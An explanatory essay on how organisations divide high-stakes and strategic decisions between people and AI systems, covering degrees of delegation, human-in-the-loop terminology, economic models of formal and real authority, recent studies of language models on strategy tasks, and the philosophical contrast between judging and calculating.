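# Keeping People in Charge of High-Stakes Decisions in Organisations

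## What it means to leave a decision to a machine

An organisation leaves a decision to a machine when it lets a computer system settle, wholly or in part, a question that a manager, an official or a board would otherwise settle. Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for forecasts, drafts, advice and much routine work. Many still refuse to let it make core strategic decisions or decisions that raise ethical questions. A serious objection to this refusal is that human decision-makers are often biased, inconsistent or less well informed than the system they overrule. The dispute is hard to judge because "the AI decides" can describe anything from a sales forecast to an automatic dismissal.

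Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that whoever delegates a task also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. A company that lets a program cancel supplier contracts, rather than just add up costs, has given it authority, and somebody must still answer for how the program uses it.

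Decisions are increasingly left to AI agents, which are programs, mostly built around a large language model, that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, gives updating a customer database and making a payment as typical actions. It notes that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything there that a person can. In late 2026 the best agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and AI systems have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Their abilities are uneven, and the methods for steering and monitoring them are imperfect. But they can read accounts, model a market and draft a restructuring plan, so arguments for human control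 can no longer assume that they can't.

### The parts of one decision

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's board must decide whether to close an ageing plant that employs 600 people and has lost money for three years. The decision involves at least eight tasks, and a machine can do a different share of each.

Someone first has to frame the question. "Should we close the plant?" and "How do we stop losing money on this product?" lead to different inquiries, and people asking the second may never consider closing the plant. An agent can suggest framings that the managers missed. Choosing a framing determines whose losses count before anyone looks at the figures. People keep that choice unless they simply accept the first framing they are given.

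Forecasting suits machines best. An agent can estimate demand, energy prices and the cost of a refit, and revise the estimates every night. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to check a result, among the features that should govern delegation, and forecasts vary widely in how verifiable they are. The company can check a prediction of next quarter's orders within months, but if it closes the plant, it can never check a prediction of what the plant would have earned over ten years after a refit. People have to decide how much to rely on such a prediction.

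An agent can also list the options: close the site, sell it, refit it, cut shifts, convert it to another product, or close it in stages. The directors still have to notice what is missing, which is hard because a board seldom chooses an option that nobody has put before it.

The next step is to weigh the consequences. Closure might save 40 million euros a year, end 600 jobs and break a promise to the union. Given a weight for each of these, a machine can rank the options and show at what point the ranking changes. Tomašev and colleagues call a task subjective to the extent that success is a matter of preference rather than fact, and they want a person to specify the values for highly subjective tasks. This is difficult in practice because, as Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) note in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an organisation has to define its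 objectives and put them in digital form before an AI can pursue them. Few boards have written down how much weight a broken promise should carry. If they supply no weights, the system will use whatever weights its design and training imply.

Approving a closure takes a moment. Software can record the approval, but the act of approving commits the company and identifies who made the commitment. Carrying out the closure takes months, and an AI agent can do much of that work, such as calculating severance pay and rerouting orders, while people handle the cases that the plan does not cover.

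After the vote, the company owes its workers an explanation. An agent can draft a clear one, but the draft is honest only if it gives the reasons the directors acted on, which is impossible if they followed a ranking they did not understand. Workers, the union and the town will also want to appeal. A machine can sort their submissions and find a mistake in the severance figures, but an appeal is pointless unless someone who hears it has the power to reopen the decision.

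*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses a shorter division into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, with a separate test for each. A prediction must be accurate, and an organisation that checks only its AI's accuracy has applied only this test. A recommendation must rest on permissible grounds, so a ranking that counted the age of the workforce against the plant could fail even if every forecast in it were right. The test for a decision is whether the person who adopted the recommendation used judgement or acted by reflex. The test for execution is whether the actor had permission and whether anyone can undo the result.

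### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have used scales for decades to describe how people and machines divide work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Five levels are enough for most decisions in organisations.

| Degree | At the plant | If nobody responds |
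|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | It forecasts losses; managers draw up the options and the board chooses | The plant stays open |
| The machine recommends | It ranks closure above sale and gives reasons | The plant stays open |
| The machine acts after approval | It prepares the notices and sends them once the board has signed | The plant stays open |
| The machine acts unless a person vetoes | It tells the board that the notices will go out on Friday | The plant closes |
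| The machine acts alone | It sends the notices and files a record | The plant closes |

The right-hand column changes only once, between approval and veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the same break in the older engineering scales, where level 5 requires a person's approval and level 6 gives the person a limited time to object. The scales treat this as one more increment, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind. The plant example supports their view, because under a veto rule an unread message or a director on holiday is enough to close the plant.

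Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, so designers can require even a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action. They grade autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They consider the operator role, in which the user plans and the agent helps on request, well suited to high-stakes expert work, where an agent's mistakes can have serious consequences and it can be unclear who is accountable if no human is involved.

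Full automation is sometimes the sensible choice. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, according to the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission. Staff could not review that many, and a poor match rarely hurts anyone, so Grab lets the system allocate trips alone and reviews how the model performs. One decision can also involve different degrees of automation. The manufacturer might let an agent calculate severance pay alone and cancel supply contracts subject to a human veto, but only provide information for the board's decision on the closure itself.

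### In, on and over the loop

Most policy documents describe these arrangements as a loop. The image comes from physical control systems, in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor, and the sensor registers the result. Extending that circuit to include a human supervisor puts a human "in the loop". The phrase later took on several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes its use in aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, from its use in autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model.

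*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the image of a loop does not fit decisions. Information reaches a decision system from many places, and the outcome does not routinely flow back to them, so there is no loop for a person to join. The objection is strong in the case of the plant, because a closure happens once and the board has no second chance to correct it. But the vocabulary is too common to drop, and Baum and Laux define it in a way that does not depend on a loop.

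On this account, a person is **in the loop** if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A board that must sign notices before they go out is in the loop, however routine its signature has become. A person is **on the loop** if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. If the notices go out by default but the board may stop them before Friday, the board is on the loop.

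**Over the loop** has no agreed meaning. PDPC uses it as a synonym for "on the loop", where a supervisor watches and can take control when something goes wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues reserve it for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. Their narrower sense is more useful because it identifies a distinct position. Directors who set spending limits in January and read the totals in December cannot stop a particular contract from ending in June. Baum and Laux class both activities as "on the loop", but they likewise note that advance limits and periodic reviews shape the process without intervening in individual decisions. Such control is useful where agents act too fast for anyone to watch, since limits can still bind them. However, Darapaneni and colleagues observe that it leads people to discover harm to individuals late.

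### Formal and real authority

A person's place in the process does not show how much that person controls. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They argue that a subordinate can gain real authority by having better information. A superior can always overrule the subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

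Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a manager, who must choose among several projects that look identical at the outset. At least one would be very damaging, so nobody wants to choose blind. Each side can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal if there is one, and receives on average a fraction α of *B*, where α measures how far the two sides' interests agree. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

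*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority, which occur with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the agent is informed 90 per cent of the time. If the board studies its business well enough to be informed 80 per cent of the time, the agent controls 18 per cent of decisions. If overload cuts that 80 per cent to 10, the agent controls 81 per cent, although the board's legal powers have not changed. Urgency also gives the agent more control. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who become involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

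Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, but an AI system can easily fill the subordinate's role. Suppose an agent framed the plant question, made the forecasts, drew up the options and ranked them, and the directors received the file the evening before they met. Their vote is valid and their formal authority is intact, but the system has most of the real authority. This matters even if the system has no ambitions of its own, because α falls below 1 whenever the system's objective differs from what the directors care about. If α is close to 1, deferring does little harm and saves a lot of work, which is a fair argument for it. But directors who have stopped informing themselves can no longer tell how high α is.

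Athey and colleagues adapt the model to ask whether an organisation should give the final say to an AI or to a human employee. The employee puts more effort into learning about the projects when he has the final say, and less as the AI improves, whoever decides. In the simplest version of their model, if the employee benefits half as much from the organisation's preferred project as from his own, an AI that is informed 80 per cent of the time cuts his effort from 1 to 0.6 when he decides and to 0.2 when the AI decides. These figures come from assumptions about motivation, not workplace data. Under the model, the organisation should still give the AI the final say if it is reliable and unbiased enough.

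### Strategic, high-stakes and retained decisions

A **strategic decision** is a rare, large commitment that sets an organisation's direction, such as a merger, a closure or entry into a market. A **high-stakes decision** is one that can seriously harm people or the organisation and is hard to reverse. The plant closure is both. Dismissing one employee for misconduct is high-stakes for that employee but is not strategic.

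PDPC grades decisions by the probability and severity of harm, and also considers reversibility. IMDA recommends human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Reversibility needs to be judged carefully, because restoring a database record does not necessarily restore the situation. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a recalled e-mail, which the recipient may already have read. A company can likewise reopen a plant a year after closing it, but by then many of the 600 workers will have moved or found other jobs.

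A **retained decision** is one that an organisation chooses to keep for people, even where a machine could make it. Unlike the other two terms, it describes a policy, not a property of the decision. The idea has a precedent in company law. Aghion and Tirole note that directors have wide powers, while shareholders keep formal authority over a few matters, such as mergers and changes to the corporate charter. Their theory also shows that reserving the right to decide for people does not give them real authority unless they know enough to decide differently.

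Two other phrases are descriptive labels rather than settled terms. "Automation creep" means that real authority passes from people to machines in small steps, without anyone explicitly deciding to transfer it. The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* calls much the same process "delegation creep". "Ethical irreducibility" is the claim that some moral judgements cannot be replaced by calculation, or lose their value if a machine makes them.

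## Why organisations keep strategic decisions with people

Some managers will not let a machine decide on a merger or a plant closure because they think it would decide badly. This objection weakens as machines improve. Other managers refuse because they worry about who would be held responsible for a mistake, whom the staff would accept as a boss, or who would lose power, and a better machine does little to settle those worries.

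### What executives report

For *Barriers to adopting automated organisational decision-making through the use of artificial intelligence*, Booyse and Scheepers (2024) interviewed 13 senior managers in South Africa, six from financial companies, six from technology start-ups and one from telecommunications. They grouped the answers into seven barriers: social ties at work, regulation and liability, the need for creativity, lack of transparency, fast-changing markets, loss of control by current decision-makers, and ethics. The chief executive of a large financial company called AI "much more operational in nature than strategic".

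Thirteen interviews can show which reasons managers give, but not how common each reason is. Booyse and Scheepers first submitted the study in September 2021, so the managers had in mind systems that each did one narrow task. Their complaint that AI can solve only very specific problems is now outdated. Another of their examples is still relevant because it didn't involve any doubt about what the system could do. One company had a system that could replace an entire call centre but never used it, because the job losses would have devastated the local community.

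Surveys from 2026 cover far more companies in much less detail. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 900 chief executives in eight countries, all at companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars or the regional equivalent. It found that 51 per cent require human approval for business-critical decisions, and 34 per cent do not let AI make decisions without human approval. The release does not include the questions, so it is unclear whether the two groups overlap. If the 34 per cent are a stricter group within the 51 per cent, about half of these companies have no approval rule even for critical decisions. If the groups are separate, 85 per cent require approval in some form. A Dataiku blog post says that in the 34 per cent, AI recommends and people approve, which fits the second reading slightly better. Neither document distinguishes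 between types of decision, such as mergers and pricing. Dataiku sells software for governing AI, so it benefits when executives worry about control.

BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members. More than a third of the chief executives said their board overestimates what AI can replace, and about 60 per cent said their board is rushing the company's AI transformation. BCG sells advice on AI, and its survey did not ask which decisions need human approval. Together, the two surveys show that many large companies reserve some approvals for people, but not that those approvals cover strategic decisions.

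### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide decision-making into prediction and judgement. **Prediction** uses known information to produce missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or how much a factory will sell next year. **Judgement**, in their narrow sense, means working out what each possible outcome of an action would be worth. Someone who chooses an action *x* when the world is in state θ receives a payoff *u*(*x*, θ). Prediction narrows down θ, while judgement supplies *u*, which textbook decision theory takes as given.

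Their example is card fraud, and some invented figures show how the two parts interact. A bank's system estimates a 10 per cent chance that a 200-euro payment is fraudulent, so approving it costs the bank 20 euros on average. Refusing the payment does no harm if it is fraudulent, but embarrasses a customer at a shop counter if it is genuine. If the bank puts the cost of that embarrassment at 10 euros, refusal costs 9 euros on average and the bank should refuse. If it puts the cost at 50 euros, refusal costs 45 euros on average and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, so unless the system becomes almost certain about each payment, somebody has to decide how much embarrassing a customer costs the bank.

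In the model that Agrawal and colleagues build on this division, prediction without judgement can be worth nothing. Suppose a company can keep a product, which is worth 10, or replace it, which will bring either 20 or 0. Two market conditions are equally likely. In each, there is a 40 per cent chance that replacement is the right move, and the company can find out whether it is only by thinking hard about that condition.

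- With neither prediction nor judgement, the company keeps the product and gets 10, since replacement would bring 8 on average.
- With a perfect forecast of the market but no judgement, it still gets 10, because it does not know what replacement would be worth in the market it foresees.
- With complete and costless judgement but no forecast, it gets 11.6 on average, because it gains only if replacement is right in both conditions.
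- With both, it gets 14.

This is a good argument for keeping people in the decision if only people can judge. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can, because AI at the time could not infer what people value outside simple closed experiments. But they also point out that people can encode their judgement in a machine. Self-driving cars, for example, became possible because engineers could describe what a car should do in each situation it might recognise.

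Agrawal and colleagues also question the common view that people are best suited to the most complex decisions. When nobody can tell what state the world is in, people fall back on a default that does tolerably well on average, and a machine can follow a default just as well. They speculate that machines may take over both the frequent cases, where the best action is known, and the rarest ones, where nothing beats a default, leaving people the cases in between. Rarity alone is therefore a poor reason to give a merger to people. It is better to ask whether careful analysis of that merger can beat a rule of thumb, and who does the analysis best.

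### Few comparable past cases

Allen and McDonald (2026) explain in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* that earlier machine-learning systems needed structured, repeatable data, which strategic decisions rarely provide. A bank, for example, makes thousands of similar loans a year and learns from the ones that fail, but it may make only one large acquisition in a decade. One of the South African managers cited Uber's disruption of the taxi business as an event no machine would have predicted.

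People face the same shortage of cases, so they reason from analogies, which can lead to very bad results. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose executives successfully modelled the business of selling cameras and film on that of razors and blades. They then treated digital images as another kind of film, and never recovered from that mistake.

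Large language models weaken this reason considerably, because they can read an unstructured file about a situation they were not trained for. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings that language models and human experts gave to the same business models. One study used 60 business models generated by an AI, and a second used 60 that people had entered in a competition. A language model's single evaluations were often inconsistent or biased, but combining many evaluations from different models, prompts and assigned roles tended to produce rankings similar to the experts'. A manager can therefore get an inexpensive second opinion by combining many such evaluations. But agreement with experts is weak evidence that a ranking is right, since the experts may be wrong and the models may share their errors.

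*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided that problem by having people and models forecast events that had not yet happened. The study used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. The people and models all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more, making 870 comparisons in total. The researchers split the same comparisons among 346 people with managerial experience. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without any technology.

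Each ranking's score was its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45 and the worst 0.04, while the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. The best model ordered 79 per cent of pairs correctly and the best investor 67 per cent. With only 30 projects, the gap between those two could be chance by the usual statistical standard (*p* = 0.063), but the gap between the model and the managers is very unlikely to be (*p* = 0.001). However, the five projects the managers ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the true top five, against 50 per cent for the best investor's choices. The managers were poor at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes, which is what an investor most needs.

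Csaszar and colleagues found direct evidence against the habit of giving a person the last word. When they averaged the best investor's ranking with the best model's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They call this an augmentation trap, in which using human judgement as a final filter adds error because the machine is already much better at a well-defined evaluation. However, they averaged independent forecasts and did not test a person who reads the model's reasoning and objects to a particular step.

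It is unclear how far these results apply to a board's decisions. Backers decided each project's fate within weeks, and the forecasters could not affect the outcome. A board weighing an acquisition also has to predict how rivals will respond and whether its own managers can merge two workforces. Csaszar and colleagues name both as open problems. They also accept that their results do not rule out the view that strategy depends on forming new theories about a business rather than on ranking proposals already written down.

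Allen and McDonald tested a longer chain of decisions by having 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation. The player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80 per cent of initial revenue, and an emerging one. The game lasts eight rounds, and early choices limit later ones. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students who had played earlier. More advanced models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average because they earned high profits from the established technology but invested too little in the new one. Models had improved on science and coding tests but not in this simulation, so an organisation can't infer strategic skill from a model's general reputation. However, the newest models tested are about a year old, so the result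 doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would perform.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that leading AI models perform at a high level on written business-school cases in 18 disciplines. Another language model graded the answers against standards that experts had written. The shortage of past cases is therefore no longer a strong reason to keep people evaluating options that someone has already described. It is a stronger reason when the outcome will depend on the company's own conduct, because few tests cover such decisions and their results are mixed.

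### Goals that are hard to specify

The score in the Back Bay Battery test depends on a choice about goals. According to the *BBB Benchmark* page, the score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the emerging technology. Allen and McDonald have good reason for that choice, because a company that underfunds its new technology may have no future. But a family firm that needs cash for its pensioners might prefer the strategy that scored badly.

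As with the plant closure, people have to decide how much weight each consideration gets, and they do so inconsistently. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* reports that, depending on their decision-making style, some executives invest up to 18 per cent more than others in important strategic initiatives after receiving identical AI advice. Where one executive would commit 50 million euros, another might commit 59 million. This is evidence that executives do more than approve the AI's advice. It is also an argument against leaving the decision to them, unless the extra nine million reflects something they know about the business. If it reflects temperament, the company's strategy depends on which executive makes the decision.

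In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) give a further reason to keep people involved. They distinguish payoff judgement, which is knowing which action to take once the situation is clear, from opportunity judgement, which is noticing that there is something to start or improve. They argue that an automated system needs both fixed in advance, while a person can adjust them as the work goes on. Small losses of skill then add up over successive improvements. If a person spots the next improvement 80 per cent of the time and the work ends at the first failure, the expected number of improvements is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A system with 10 per cent less skill spots it 72 per cent of the time and can expect 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6, which is more than a third fewer.

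From this, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because they raise the value of the flexible person who uses them. They call this a paradox. It follows from the assumption that the machine's judgement can at best equal the person's. That was reasonable for software that followed fixed rules, but it is doubtful for an agent that revises its plan halfway through a task. Agrawal and colleagues also say that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgement.

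Better AI can also help specify goals. A model can estimate how much weight directors have given to jobs, debt and market share, using ten years of board minutes or the directors' choices between pairs of outcomes. These estimates reflect what the board has valued so far, but companies often change their priorities when they make a strategic decision, as when a manufacturer decides to become a service business. The difficulty of specifying goals therefore remains a reason for people to set and revise them, though it is a weaker reason for people to pick the option once the goals are clear.

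### Private and unrecorded knowledge

Executives know things that are not in any file, such as that the finance director of a target company is about to resign or that two plant managers will never work together. Athey and colleagues argue for human authority partly because of such knowledge. In their example, a hiring manager may notice qualities in an applicant that do not appear on the CV. The Kickstarter tournament could not test this advantage because people and machines received the same summaries.

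*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in the role of a chief executive who must move money between business units. Four advisers, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, disagree, and each knows something the others do not. The models nearly always produced a plan that met the financial constraints, but they were much worse at judging how bold the plan should be, and they sometimes adopted one adviser's view entirely. The study is weak evidence about current systems because it covered five small or old models and ran each scenario once. It also did not test how models cope with advisers who withhold information, since a single model voiced all four advisers and then made the decision. A real finance director may keep bad news quiet until bonuses have been settled.

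Companies can narrow the gap by recording more. Agents can already search e-mail and meeting transcripts, and they make better use of what they find as they improve. But people react to being recorded. Booyse and Scheepers cite warnings in earlier research that organisations would have to monitor employees much more closely to gather the data, and that employees might feel a loss of autonomy. A supplier who hints at trouble over lunch may stop doing so once the conversation is transcribed and stored. Private knowledge will therefore become a weaker reason for keeping decisions with people, but it will probably remain one. On its own, it does not show that the person who has the knowledge should decide, because that person could pass it on to the machine. The case for leaving the decision with that person also depends on why people bother to find things out.

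### Liability and legitimacy

In Dataiku's survey, 79 per cent of chief executives were concerned about legal exposure from AI agents. Booyse and Scheepers also list liability among their barriers, although the managers they quote under that heading talk mostly about job losses and the chance that governments will tax companies that automate. Liability would still be a reason to keep strategic decisions with people even if AI became very good, because making fewer mistakes doesn't change who pays for those that remain. A company can't pass a damages claim to a program, and its directors have legal duties of their own.

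It is less clear what follows from liability. If a system had long forecast better than the board, directors who ignored it would have to explain why. Csaszar and colleagues add that their models wrote out an analysis before each choice, which others can inspect and dispute, whereas an executive's gut feeling cannot be examined. A written rationale may not match the process that produced the answer, but the same is true of a director's spoken explanation. Liability is therefore a reason to have an identifiable person who can explain the decision, but it does not entitle that person to disregard the system.

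Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected accept the decision-maker. The chief architect of a large South African financial company told Booyse and Scheepers: "I don't personally see us working for digital bosses". Others doubted that a machine could motivate a team or keep the bond between a leader and the staff. More accurate forecasts would not resolve this objection. Familiarity might weaken it, since people already take driving directions and credit decisions from software, but learning from software that your division is closing is a different experience from getting driving directions.

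The evidence on owners points the other way. In Dataiku's survey, 62 per cent of chief executives said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI, and BCG also found boards impatient for results. A board that wants savings from AI may still strongly object to a machine choosing a merger partner, and neither survey asked directors or shareholders about that. Still, these figures give little support to executives who say that owners would never accept more automation.

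### Managers' interest in keeping power

The executives who now make strategic decisions also decide whether to automate them. The South African managers told Booyse and Scheepers that decision-makers fear losing control and that people whose jobs are in danger will resist. One manager expected these people to "try and sabotage it" unless they received new roles. The managers also said that AI could make better, more consistent and less biased decisions than people, so they did not blame the resistance on poor technology.

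Managers' wish to keep power is not a good reason for an organisation to leave decisions with them. That wish also grows stronger as AI improves, because managers have more to lose to a good system than to a poor one. Its main effect on the debate is to make the other reasons for keeping decisions with people harder to assess. When chief executives tell BCG that boards overestimate what AI can replace, they may well be right, because they see the systems at work every day, but they also have an interest in protecting their own jobs. One check is whether executives apply the same standard to themselves. If they automate their subordinates' decisions to improve accuracy but exempt their own because those require intuition, they should be able to explain how the two cases differ.

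Self-interest can nevertheless work in the organisation's favour, because people put more effort into decisions that they control.

### Authority as a reason to make an effort

Athey and colleagues calculate this with a model adapted from Aghion and Tirole's. The AI finds the project that is best for the organisation with probability *E*. A manager who puts in effort *e* learns what the projects are worth with probability *e*, at a personal cost of *e*²/2. The project that is best for the organisation is worth 1 to the organisation and β to the manager. The project that is best for the manager is worth 1 to the manager and α to the organisation. If neither the manager nor the AI finds anything out, no project goes ahead and the payoff is 0.

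A manager who has the final say chooses their own favourite if they know which it is, and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion. An AI that has the final say chooses the organisation's favourite if it has found it, and otherwise the organisation accepts the manager's proposal. The organisation's average payoffs are therefore:

- if the manager decides, *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*;
- if the AI decides, *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

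The manager adds effort until the burden of a little more equals its benefit. With the final say, the manager gets 1 from learning about the projects, compared with an expected *E*β from relying on the AI, so effort is 1 − *E*β. Without the final say, the manager benefits from learning only when the AI has failed, so effort is 1 − *E*.

If α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and *E* = 0.5, the manager is fairly loyal and the AI is mediocre. When the manager has the final say, the manager makes an effort of 0.75. The organisation gets the manager's favourite project, worth 0.9, three times in four, and gets the AI's suggestion, worth 1, in half of the remaining cases. The average is 0.675 + 0.125 = 0.80. When the AI has the final say, the manager's effort drops to 0.5. The AI succeeds half the time, and the organisation gets the manager's favourite in half of the remaining cases, so the average is 0.5 + 0.225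 = 0.725. The organisation does better when the manager decides, even though the manager's favourite is worth slightly less to it than the AI's suggestion.

The results for other values of *E* are as follows.

| Chance that the AI finds the best project (*E*) | Manager's effort, manager decides | Manager's effort, AI decides | Payoff, manager decides | Payoff, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
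| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.819 | 0.756 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

These figures are calculated directly from the payoff functions. Athey and colleagues also give a simplified condition for this cost function, under which the AI should have the final say whenever *E* is below α. That condition does not follow from their payoffs and is inconsistent with the table.

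A mediocre AI leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI, because the manager's effort falls faster than the AI improves. Athey and colleagues describe this as the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel". If the AI has the final say, the payoff falls from 0.90 to a low of about 0.72 when *E* is 0.44, and returns to 0.90 only when *E* reaches 0.89. If the manager has the final say, the payoff falls to just under 0.80 and recovers when *E* reaches 0.9.

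The loss depends on the generous assumption that a manager without an AI always finds out what the projects are worth. If the manager's favourite project brings them 0.6 instead of 1, their effort without an AI is 0.6 and the organisation gets 0.54. An AI with *E* = 0.5 then raises the organisation's payoff to 0.68 if the manager decides and to 0.635 if the AI decides. The AI now helps, but the manager should still have the final say. The two arrangements still give the same payoff at *E* = 0.875.

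The case for giving the manager the final say is more sensitive to loyalty. It holds only if the manager is loyal enough to choose well but still gains enough from having the final say to work harder. If the manager's favourite project is worth only 0.6 to the organisation, with β still at 0.5, the AI should have the final say however weak it is. The same is true if α and β are both 0.9, because a manager who likes the organisation's favourite project almost as much as their own gains little from having the final say, and so works hardly any harder.

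Athey and colleagues conclude from this that an organisation that gives the AI the final say, but still needs people to find things out when it fails, may do better with a less reliable AI than it could afford, which they call an "unreliable" AI. An organisation that leaves the final say with people may even gain from an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the staff dislike so much that they work harder to avoid having to accept them. Companies probably wouldn't buy such a system on purpose, but they should measure an AI's effect on the whole decision, including the effort of the people around it, before paying for a more accurate one. The model leaves out the option of paying people for that effort.

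However loyal the manager is, the argument no longer holds once *E* reaches α. From then on, the AI's suggestion is worth at least as much on average as the manager's favourite, so the manager's extra effort no longer benefits the organisation when the manager decides. If the AI decides, the organisation gets *E* plus whatever the manager can recover when the AI fails. This defence of human authority is therefore temporary, and with α at 0.9 and β at 0.5 it ends slightly before *E* reaches α, at 0.875.

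A board would have trouble telling when that point had come. The model assumes that everyone knows *E*. A bank can measure *E* for card fraud because it sees thousands of outcomes a month, but a company that makes one large acquisition every few years can't. Suppose an AI picked the best option in five strategic decisions in a row. A system with *E* = 0.9 would do that 59 per cent of the time, and one with *E* = 0.7 would do it 17 per cent of the time. The board should give the final say to the first system but not the second, yet it couldn't reliably tell them apart even after a perfect record over perhaps twenty years.

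## Whether some ethical judgements are beyond calculation

Many people who would let a machine forecast demand would not let it decide whether to break a promise to 600 workers. They often appeal to ethical irreducibility, which conflates the claim that a machine cannot make certain moral judgements well with the claim that it should not make them even if it could. The first claim could turn out false if machines improve, but the second would still stand because it depends mainly on who must answer for a decision. Whether a machine can judge well is partly a question of fact, and for fifty years sceptics have relied on a contrast between judging and calculating.

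### From Arendt to management theory

The political theorist Hannah Arendt drew this contrast between people in 1971, in a New York Review of Books essay on the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American policy in Vietnam that newspapers had just published. She described able officials, some of them trained in game theory and systems analysis, who put numbers on everything. These problem-solvers, she wrote, "did not judge, they calculated". In 1965, for example, the senior Pentagon official John McNaughton divided American aims into 70 per cent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent giving its people a better and freer life.

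Arendt argued that officials must not choose an action that could start a general war, even if they calculate an 80 per cent chance that it will not, because the other 20 per cent is too terrible. A defender of calculation can reply that officials who reason this way have calculated badly, since a competent analyst multiplies the chance of a disaster by its size. Arendt would have rejected this, because she thought the risk had an "incalculable quality". But much of her evidence suggests a simpler failure. The officials she studied had disregarded years of accurate intelligence reports, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what careful calculation could achieve.

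Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, quoted Arendt's remark in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) and applied the contrast to machines. According to the Social Science Research Council's short summary of the book, he regarded deciding as a computation that people can eventually program. He saw choosing as a product of judgement, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. He thought computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

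Weizenbaum also claimed that machines should not judge. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even reach correct ones, but always on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". That objection would stand even if the machine were right every time, so evidence about accuracy cannot settle it.

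The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith revised the contrast for the era of machine learning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations, however skilfully, without any commitment to whether they match the world. He defines judgement as deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. A system with judgement could tell its model of the plant from the plant itself, and would care if the two differed. Smith sees no route to judgement from current methods, though he does not say that only humans could ever have it.

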